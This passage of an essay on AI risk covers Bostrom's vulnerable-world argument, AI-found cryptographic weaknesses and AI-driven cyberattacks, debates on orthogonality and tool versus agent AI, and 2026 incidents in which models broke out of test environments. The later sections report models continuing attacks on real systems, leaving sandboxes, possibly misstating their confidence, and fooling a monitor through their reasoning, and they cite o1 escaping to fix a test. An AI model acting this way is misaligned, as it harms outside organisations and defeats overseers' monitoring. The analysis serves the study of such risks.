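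Researchers could also follow firms for several years after they reorganise around AI. If the gains are only delayed, they should keep growing as firms gain experience, but if they are limited, they should level off early, even in the firms that have changed most. Well-run firms tend to adopt new technology first, so a fair comparison would need some firms to start earlier than others for reasons unrelated to how well they are run.

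Economists could use changes in spending to estimate the elasticity of substitution, on which Jones and Tonetti's results depend. When the price of one kind of work falls a hundredfold, spending on it relative to spending on everything else falls to a tenth of its former level if the elasticity is 0.5, and rises tenfold if it is 1.5. Spending on AI is rising fast, but much of it pays for data centres built ahead of demand, and some reflects AI taking over new tasks. Work that machines have done for years, such as routine translation, would give a cleaner measurement.

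In Jones and Tonetti's model, nearly all income eventually goes to workers if some tasks always need people, and to the owners of machines if machines take over everything. American workers' share of business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. That counts slightly against the idea that some tasks will always need people, but the share was already falling long before any company could buy an AI agent.

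## How greater capability creates new dangers

An AI that does exactly what its users ask can still make the world more dangerous, because some users will ask for harmful things. A system that makes problems easier to solve in general will also help with problems most people would rather leave unsolved, including some that protect people only while nobody can solve them. Hopes for a general problem solver usually rest on examples such as better drugs and better schools, which almost everyone wants.

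### Bostrom's urn

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are inventions that do good, and grey balls do both good and harm. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of his argument, quotes his description of a black ball as a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, but they cannot undo an invention once it is made.

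A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are so hard to make that only governments have produced them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to build a bomb at home from ordinary materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people, and cities probably couldn't survive.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which he thinks describes our world, governments can't reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, countries can't reliably cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that someone will be willing to do almost any given thing. The devastation needn't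 be intended. If the climate were far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, people could have ruined it by heating their homes.

Suppose that each new invention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being ruinous. The chance of drawing 1,000 balls without a black one is

$$\left(\frac{999}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A civilisation that draws ten balls a year takes a century to make 1,000 draws. If AI made discovery ten times as fast, as Amodei expects in biology, it would take ten years. The chance of surviving all 1,000 draws is 37% in both cases, but the faster civilisation has a tenth of the time to notice a danger and respond.

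A long run of safe draws is somewhat reassuring. Someone who initially thought the urn was equally likely to contain no black balls or one in every thousand should, after 1,000 safe draws, lower their estimate of the chance that it contains any from 50% to about 27%. But a civilisation that had drawn a black ball would not have survived to count its draws, and inventions based on much deeper science may not resemble earlier ones.

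Bostrom's remedies are much stronger global government and policing good enough to stop anyone from using a black ball, which might require constantly watching everyone. He recognises that a tyrant would welcome the same powers. His argument is conditional on the urn containing a black ball, which he doesn't claim to know.

### Recipes for ruin

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies the idea to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any mental task. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could kill, say, more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one, but Nielsen thinks that a deep understanding of nature always has both good and bad uses, so a system powerful enough to find the helpful truths will also find dangerous ones. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors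 and much of modern molecular biology, and the same physics helped lead to nuclear weapons.

Many researchers hope to make AI safe through alignment, getting a system to do what people intend and to refuse harmful requests. Nielsen doubts that this removes the danger, because refusals protect the world only if every capable system refuses. Armies are unlikely to accept a model that withholds dangerous facts, and other developers may not bother with safeguards. People can also remove safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

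A few people want to end the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin in its possession to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI could give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

Weapons, like medicines, take laboratories and materials to develop, and this limits what intelligence alone can achieve. Nielsen suggests that scarcity of material may be the reason there are no home-made nuclear bombs. However, an attacker needs nobody's consent, whereas a drug company has to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and persuade doctors. Additional intelligence could therefore help more with causing harm than with curing disease.

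Nielsen thinks the best objection is that people have usually allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose, as they did with the ozone hole. He expects this approach to keep working in the short term. It could fail if AI improves faster than institutions can adapt, and experts may not foresee such rapid progress. Admiral William Leahy, for example, who advised President Truman and knew a great deal about explosives, told him that the atomic bomb would never go off.

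But the urn metaphor leaves out that inventors can sometimes tell an invention is dangerous before they make it. Mirror bacteria would be organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, and some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Researchers who had been working towards them saw the danger, published a warning in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. In this case, a better understanding of biology prevented an invention. It helped that only the few specialists who could have made such an organism had to agree to stop. If AI let thousands of people do the same work, such an agreement would be much harder to reach.

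### An optimist's list of dangers

Amodei shares much of this worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he imagines his "country of geniuses" suddenly appearing and asks what a national security adviser should fear. He answers that the geniuses might have goals of their own. Even if they obey, he warns, terrorists could use them to kill on a huge scale, a government or company could use them to seize power, workers could lose their jobs faster than they can find new ones, and so much change at once could have effects nobody foresaw.

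He fears biological weapons more than any other destructive use. People with the skill to make one have usually spent years in training and have careers to lose, so very few of them want to. An AI that could guide an untrained person through the whole process would give the skill to people who have the motive. He also thinks attackers have an advantage in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise tests, vaccines and treatment. He is more hopeful about defending computers.

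Amodei thinks the world can get through this period, but not by halting AI, because others would keep developing it. He favours safeguards on models and laws that make companies disclose what they find. He also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China to give democracies more time. As the head of an AI company, he has an obvious interest in concluding that nobody can stop developing AI. His list of dangers is more persuasive because it gives governments reasons to restrict his business, although warning that a product is powerful can also help to sell it.

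### When security depends on problems staying hard

Cryptography is the clearest case in which solving a problem can do harm. When someone connects to a bank's website, the two computers have to agree on a secret key even though anybody may be listening. They do this with a calculation that is easy in one direction and extremely hard in reverse. RSA, a method from the 1970s, uses multiplication. Multiplying the primes 1,009 and 2,003 to get 2,021,027 is easy, but someone who sees only the answer has to search for the two primes, and real keys use primes with hundreds of digits.

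Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different one-way calculation that allows shorter keys. With the common 256-bit curves, the best published attack by an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years.

Nobody has proved that either problem must be hard. Cryptographers assume they are because clever people have tried to solve them for decades and failed. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might undermine this assumption. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month later showed that a machine can solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades.

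By then AI had found some weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with a Claude model and announced in July. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The reduced version scrambles the data fewer times than the real one does. Neither attack affected any system in use.

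On December 2, the NSA, the American agency that makes and breaks codes, and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography that people rely on. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics, and the remedy is to switch to methods based on different mathematics.

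Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic curves, so the American standards agency, NIST, spent years choosing replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, which were already available. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their findings don't affect these standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public, but they are rushing to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They have also restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

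They haven't said which cryptography is affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the public clues. The internet company Cloudflare had received a briefing, and its head, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one very common elliptic curve was broken. This is unconfirmed. Cryptographers also call a method broken if any attack beats its intended security, even if the attack is impractical. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹²⁸ would be 268 million times as fast, but the computer in the example above would still need 40,000 years to complete it.

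The assurance about the public also covers only immediate threats. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA release warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. If somebody copied a hospital's encrypted records in 2026, the hospital can't protect those copies by changing its encryption in 2027.

### Whether to slow the research

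The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that researchers should keep looking for such weaknesses. She wants companies to be careful about how they disclose discoveries, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried to break it in the open and failed. She also argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop an adversary from making the same ones. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

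The December findings support her, since two companies reached them separately and their early warning let others start to prepare. But the findings also suggest a limit to her argument. Both companies are American and have some of the world's strongest models, so a pause might have given people more time while everyone else caught up. Nobody outside the companies and governments knows how much time, and a pause would have helped little unless people had used it to change their encryption, which few do without a known threat.

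Defenders have an unusual advantage in cryptography because they choose the problem that attackers must solve. Suppose that breaking a key of *n* bits takes 2^(*n*/2) steps, and somebody finds an attack that takes only 2^(*n*/4). Doubling the length of the key restores the original protection, though calculations become somewhat slower. But if someone found an attack in which the number of steps grew only as a low fixed power of *n*, no practical key would be long enough. Making the problem tractable in this sense, which is the one computer scientists use, would harm everyone who relied on it being hard.

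Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, since the world is replacing its old ones and can still change its choices. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptography relies on, or that we live in "Minicrypt". Nobody has proved that we don't live in Minicrypt, which is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world where people who already share a secret key can communicate privately, but strangers can't safely agree on one over an open line.

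### Old weaknesses and tireless attackers

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers use programs in which AI agents search a target for weaknesses, try to get in and adjust when they fail. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that developers wrote these programs to help companies test their own defences. Criminals now run them with cheap open models or with better ones, buying access from illegal resellers.

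According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses involved are new, and the tools give typical attackers no ability they couldn't already obtain. The tools are faster, cheaper and more thorough than a person, but they are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The centre judged that good security practice, such as protecting passwords and installing updates, can prevent nearly everything it had seen.

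An attacker can become much more dangerous just by being more thorough. Suppose a company has 200 machines connected to the internet, and each has a 1% chance of an overlooked weakness. A human hacker with time to check ten of them finds a way in about 10% of the time. An AI agent that checks all 200 finds one about 87% of the time. To bring the risk back to 10%, the company would have to make weaknesses twenty times rarer. It could run the same tool on its own machines first, but it would then have to fix whatever the tool found.

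Defenders tend to get stuck when fixing weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that David Chismon, an NCSC official, expected AI to favour attackers for the time being. Chismon cited researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A hospital may know that an old machine is unsafe and still need money, permission and a quiet period to replace it. An automated defender that breaks the machine by mistake may stop an operation, whereas an attacker who does so loses nothing. More intelligence therefore helps with most of an attacker's work but a smaller part of a defender's.

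When Chismon wrote, software companies had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC then reported a rise that had happened within weeks. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had warned in an open letter that there was only "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell both AI models and cyber defences. The companies also wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

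The NCSC's reassurance about good practice covers only the attacks of one autumn. A week later, it announced that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The centre called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If attackers get models like these, they may no longer depend on weaknesses that their victims could have fixed.

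### Growing through the danger

Stopping invention would have risks too, because natural pandemics would keep coming and countries would keep their nuclear weapons. Suppose the dangers already in the world have a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying civilisation each year. If people stopped inventing things, civilisation's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years would be 37%, the same as for 1,000 draws from Bostrom's urn. If they kept inventing and found a lasting protection after 200 years, the chance of surviving until then would be 82%.

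In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell model an economy in which technology creates dangers and people can spend money to reduce them. They argue that speeding up all technology equally can raise the risk of catastrophe in the next few years while lowering the risk that one ever happens.

One reason, as in the example, is that a faster civilisation spends less time at each dangerous stage. The other is that people will give up a larger share of their income for safety as they get richer. When someone's income doubles, the second half usually does less for her than the first, but she has at least as much life to lose. Risk in the model can rise at first and then fall as a society becomes rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have found it for some kinds of pollution, which got worse as countries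 industrialised and improved once people could afford to reduce it.

Whether the result applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. If it builds up year by year, faster progress helps. If each invention brings its own risk, as in the urn, faster progress doesn't change the chance of surviving a given number of them. If people need a fixed time to respond, faster progress does harm. Suppose governments take five years to deal with a dangerous invention. If one arrives every ten years, they face at most one at a time, but if one arrives every year, they face five at once.

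Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can raise the overall risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed is itself dangerous. AI gives some reason to worry about both. Researchers can find a mathematical weakness in an encryption method in weeks, but replacing that method in banks, hospitals and power stations normally takes years, and extra money can speed up the work only to a limited extent.

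### Choosing what comes first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people from them. This strategy can work without preventing a dangerous invention forever, as long as the protection arrives first.

Post-quantum cryptography is a good example of preparing a defense before it is needed, although its designers were preparing for quantum computers rather than AI. NIST began looking for replacements for existing methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in August 2024, about two years before AI companies found the weaknesses they disclosed in December. If someone had found the same weaknesses in 2015, there would have been no agreed standard to move to. On a smaller scale, Anthropic and OpenAI also gave defenders time to prepare by telling the American government before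 the public and keeping their methods secret while others change their systems.

Biologists could develop better air filtration, faster vaccine production and routine testing of sewage for new viruses before AI makes engineered diseases easier to produce. These defenses would also help against natural diseases, so they would be worth having even if nobody ever tried to make a biological weapon.

Other technologies are harder to sort. A laboratory that learns why one virus spreads faster than another can design better vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Anthropic's papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards, could help attackers find a weakness or help defenders rule one out. If Nielsen is right that deep understanding always enables harm as well as good, the proposal works best for finished products, such as filters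 and encryption standards, and worst for basic science.

Speeding up protection is usually easier than slowing down dangerous technology. A company that delays a dangerous but profitable product may lose the market to a rival, and a country that gives up a line of weapons research can't easily tell whether others have done the same. But a single government or charity can pay for a vaccine factory without asking anyone else to stop what they are doing.

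## Whether general systems are more dangerous than specialised ones

Besides helping people who want to do harm, a general AI system might do harm that nobody asked for. Yudkowsky and Soares fear this because a system that can steer events in many kinds of environment can also get round obstacles. A chess program can't get round a locked door because it can only work out chess moves. A system that can deal with software, money and people has many more ways past a restriction, including some its makers never thought of.

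Suppose a system knows five ways around a restriction, and there is an independent 99% chance that its makers have blocked each one. The chance that they have blocked all five is about 95%. If the system knows 500 ways, the chance that they have blocked them all is under 1%.

A system also needs some reason to look for a way round obstacles. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its makers want that. They cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. They add that companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them.

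Two older ideas complete the argument. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help with nearly every final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Such a robot could resist being switched off without any malice towards people, but only if it understood what an off switch does.

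### A charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce it to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The argument's conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept each premise on its own, but they think the two use "intelligence" in different senses. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If so, the argument makes the same mistake as "feathers are light, and what is light can't be dark, so feathers can't be dark", which uses "light" in two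 senses.

Müller and Cannon then try using "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. AlphaZero has superhuman instrumental intelligence at chess, but it is harmless because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win more games by securing its electricity supply or disabling its opponents. They call this stepping outside the frame of the problem. A foot soldier looks for the best way to carry out an order, while a general keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

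Müller and Cannon think a system that could reason about being turned off could also question its goal. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that enjoyment matters more than winning, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. On the standard argument, it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no principled reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

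### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that all intelligence is instrumental. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he agrees that a superintelligent Go program could consider every thought on Müller and Cannon's list, but doubts that it would accept them all. A more intelligent system is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", then "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal" is also false, and a more intelligent program would be more likely to notice.

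He applies the same reasoning to changing goals. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. It would switch in unusual cases, for example if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first changed its goal, and offered a huge number of them if it did.

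Häggström concedes that his reasoning fails if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any such agent who knew them would act on them. He also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular. He says that a machine that gave up paperclips for something worthier never had paperclips as its final goal, but this assumes that stable final goals of that kind are possible.

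The charge of equivocating on "intelligence" fails because both premises can use the same definition. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This ability is general because it works in many environments, and instrumental because it serves goals. An agent can also find new means by looking beyond the original framing of a problem without questioning its goal. For example, a burglar who gives up on picking a lock may bribe the guard instead without asking whether he should steal.

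Müller and Cannon have a stronger case if they challenge the second premise directly. Häggström gives his paperclip machine a single goal by which it judges everything, so it keeps that goal. Training gives a language model many tendencies, some of which conflict, rather than a single goal written in by its developers. Such a system might well revise its aims as people do. It could revise good aims as easily as bad ones, though, so this isn't necessarily reassuring. Müller and Cannon themselves allow that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was ethically best.

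The second premise is also only that dangerous combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. How much to worry depends on how likely training is to produce one. Häggström puts the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%, but he bases that estimate on a book-length argument rather than on these two premises.

### How strongly a system pursues its goals

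A system can have a goal without seizing every opportunity to advance it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a range of thermostats, starting with an ordinary one. A more capable one might also control the windows, and an extreme one might buy up research companies and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace also imagines an AI that helps make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting as a manager would, but never tries to manipulate everybody's brains, because its makers didn't design it to behave that way.

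She thinks the market may favour such systems. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways, and customers would have similar reasons to avoid an AI that pursued its goals too zealously. But she expects customers to accept more zeal than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

A system could therefore know a great deal about every domain and still have no drive to do anything beyond answering the question it was asked.

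### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based a proposal on this separation in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a letter or designing a spacecraft, and that none of these services needs every ability. He proposes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. When people want something new, another service develops a system to do it. Drexler says that "comprehensive" means the same as "general" in AGI, so the collection could do everything a general agent could.

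Translation is Drexler's example of a job that needs wide knowledge but no ambitions. A system that translates scientific and historical books does better work if it knows chemistry and history, but its task is still only to turn one text into another. Acquiring money or resisting a shutdown would only waste computing time. Drexler accepts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and infers that a very high level can go with a small, finite one.

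He also separates learning from doing. A person learns on the job, but a company can pool the experience of many self-driving cars, train new software centrally and test it before releasing it. A hundred thousand cars gather more than eleven years of driving experience in an hour. The software in each car need not change while in use, so its makers know what they have released. They can also have independently built systems check one another's work, which would be harder if one agent did everything.

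The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler over several months but remained sceptical of many of its conclusions in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). One difficulty is that weak services are hard to combine into a system that competes with a single agent, while powerful ones are harder to make safe individually.

Another objection, made in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that agents have an economic advantage over systems that only give information, because they are better at taking action. If a job has 50 steps and an AI takes five seconds on each, an agent finishes in about four minutes. If a person spends two minutes approving each step, the job takes more than an hour and a half, and most customers would rather not wait. Drexler replies that this pressure is weak for important strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people have time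 to judge the advice. He is probably right about decisions such as whether to build a factory, but most work consists of smaller decisions.

General systems have also been cheaper to build than Drexler expected. He doubted that developers would gain much by training one system to hold conversations, drive and do AI research. Language models don't do everything on that list, but a single model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, and it has to learn only once what these tasks have in common.

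A collection of services can also turn into something like an agent. If one service makes plans, another writes software, a third spends money and a fourth coordinates them, together they may pursue a goal that none of them has alone. Drexler acknowledged that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that services could help people build such agents, and that avoiding unintended agent-like behaviour needed further study.

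His proposal therefore works better as a rule for using AI than as a forecast of how companies would build it. A hospital can use a very general model to summarise patients' notes without giving it access to the payroll or letting it run overnight. Limiting what a system may do reduces its usefulness much less than limiting what it knows. But somebody has to keep enforcing the limits, even when removing them would save money.

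### Narrow tools that are dangerous

A specialised system with no goals of its own can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and his colleagues described an experiment with their company's software for designing drugs. The software normally penalised toxic molecules, but they changed it to reward toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them.

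Tools for designing proteins and genomes raise the same worry in biology, but their narrowness can make them easier to protect against misuse. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the DNA they trained the model on, and it remained useful for most other biology. Someone with the right data and enough skill could still train the model on those viruses.

A person using a narrow tool still has to choose the target, interpret the results and do the laboratory work. A general agent could take over some of those steps and operate the narrow tool itself. General systems therefore make specialised ones more dangerous too, because they let people use tools they couldn't have used alone. Replacing one general agent with many services, as Drexler proposed, wouldn't remove this danger, and he listed help for "bad actors" among the proposal's risks.

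### The break-ins of 2026

Incidents during security tests in 2026 give some evidence of what general agents do when a restriction fails. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in records its first search had missed, and a much wider search then found no others as serious.

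The four tests were hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. The models worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours per run.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment published in September, which concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had recklessly continued the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions, no cooperation between them and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Its examination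 of the fourth case was only preliminary, and it has asked METR to investigate all four independently.

The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying because it carried on even when Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

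The finding about concealment covers the models' actions, but it is less certain that they reported their beliefs accurately. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it sometimes expressed more confidence than it had.

The faulty set-up explains how the models reached real systems, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which UK AI Security Institute testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. The September assessment doesn't cover that case, so its finding about concealment doesn't apply to it.

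Anthropic then tested several models in simulated versions of the incidents. The table gives the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful in a hacking exercise and the share in which it tried to leave its test environment during ordinary technical work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
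| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These are all general-purpose models, so breadth alone can't explain such large differences. Training explains at least some of them. Anthropic left out some exercises that reward a model for stopping when it can't do a task legitimately when it trained Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. When it trained another version from the same point midway through training with more of these exercises, the average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 instead of 4.1, on a scale where 10 is worst. In a simulation based on the OpenAI incident, none of the ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs.

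The exact percentages deserve caution because another AI was used to try to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever a model's output described its surroundings as simulated, the description was correct.

Autonomy made the incidents worse because nobody had to approve the next step during many hours of work. A person checking each action would probably have stopped the attacks early, but the delay would have removed much of the benefit the testers wanted from an agent.

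Breadth mattered most in the Mythos 5 incident. The model needed an account on a public service, and getting one involved ordinary obstacles that a program built only to find software flaws could not have handled. When its first plan failed, it found another. This is the ability Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, although the model used it to finish an assigned exercise rather than to pursue an aim of its own. Anthropic tested only general-purpose models, so its results can't show how a specialised hacking agent would have behaved.

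The model's reasoning would also have weakened a safeguard. Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems, which uses another AI to look for dangerous behaviour, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's written explanation that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 had been trying to evade oversight.
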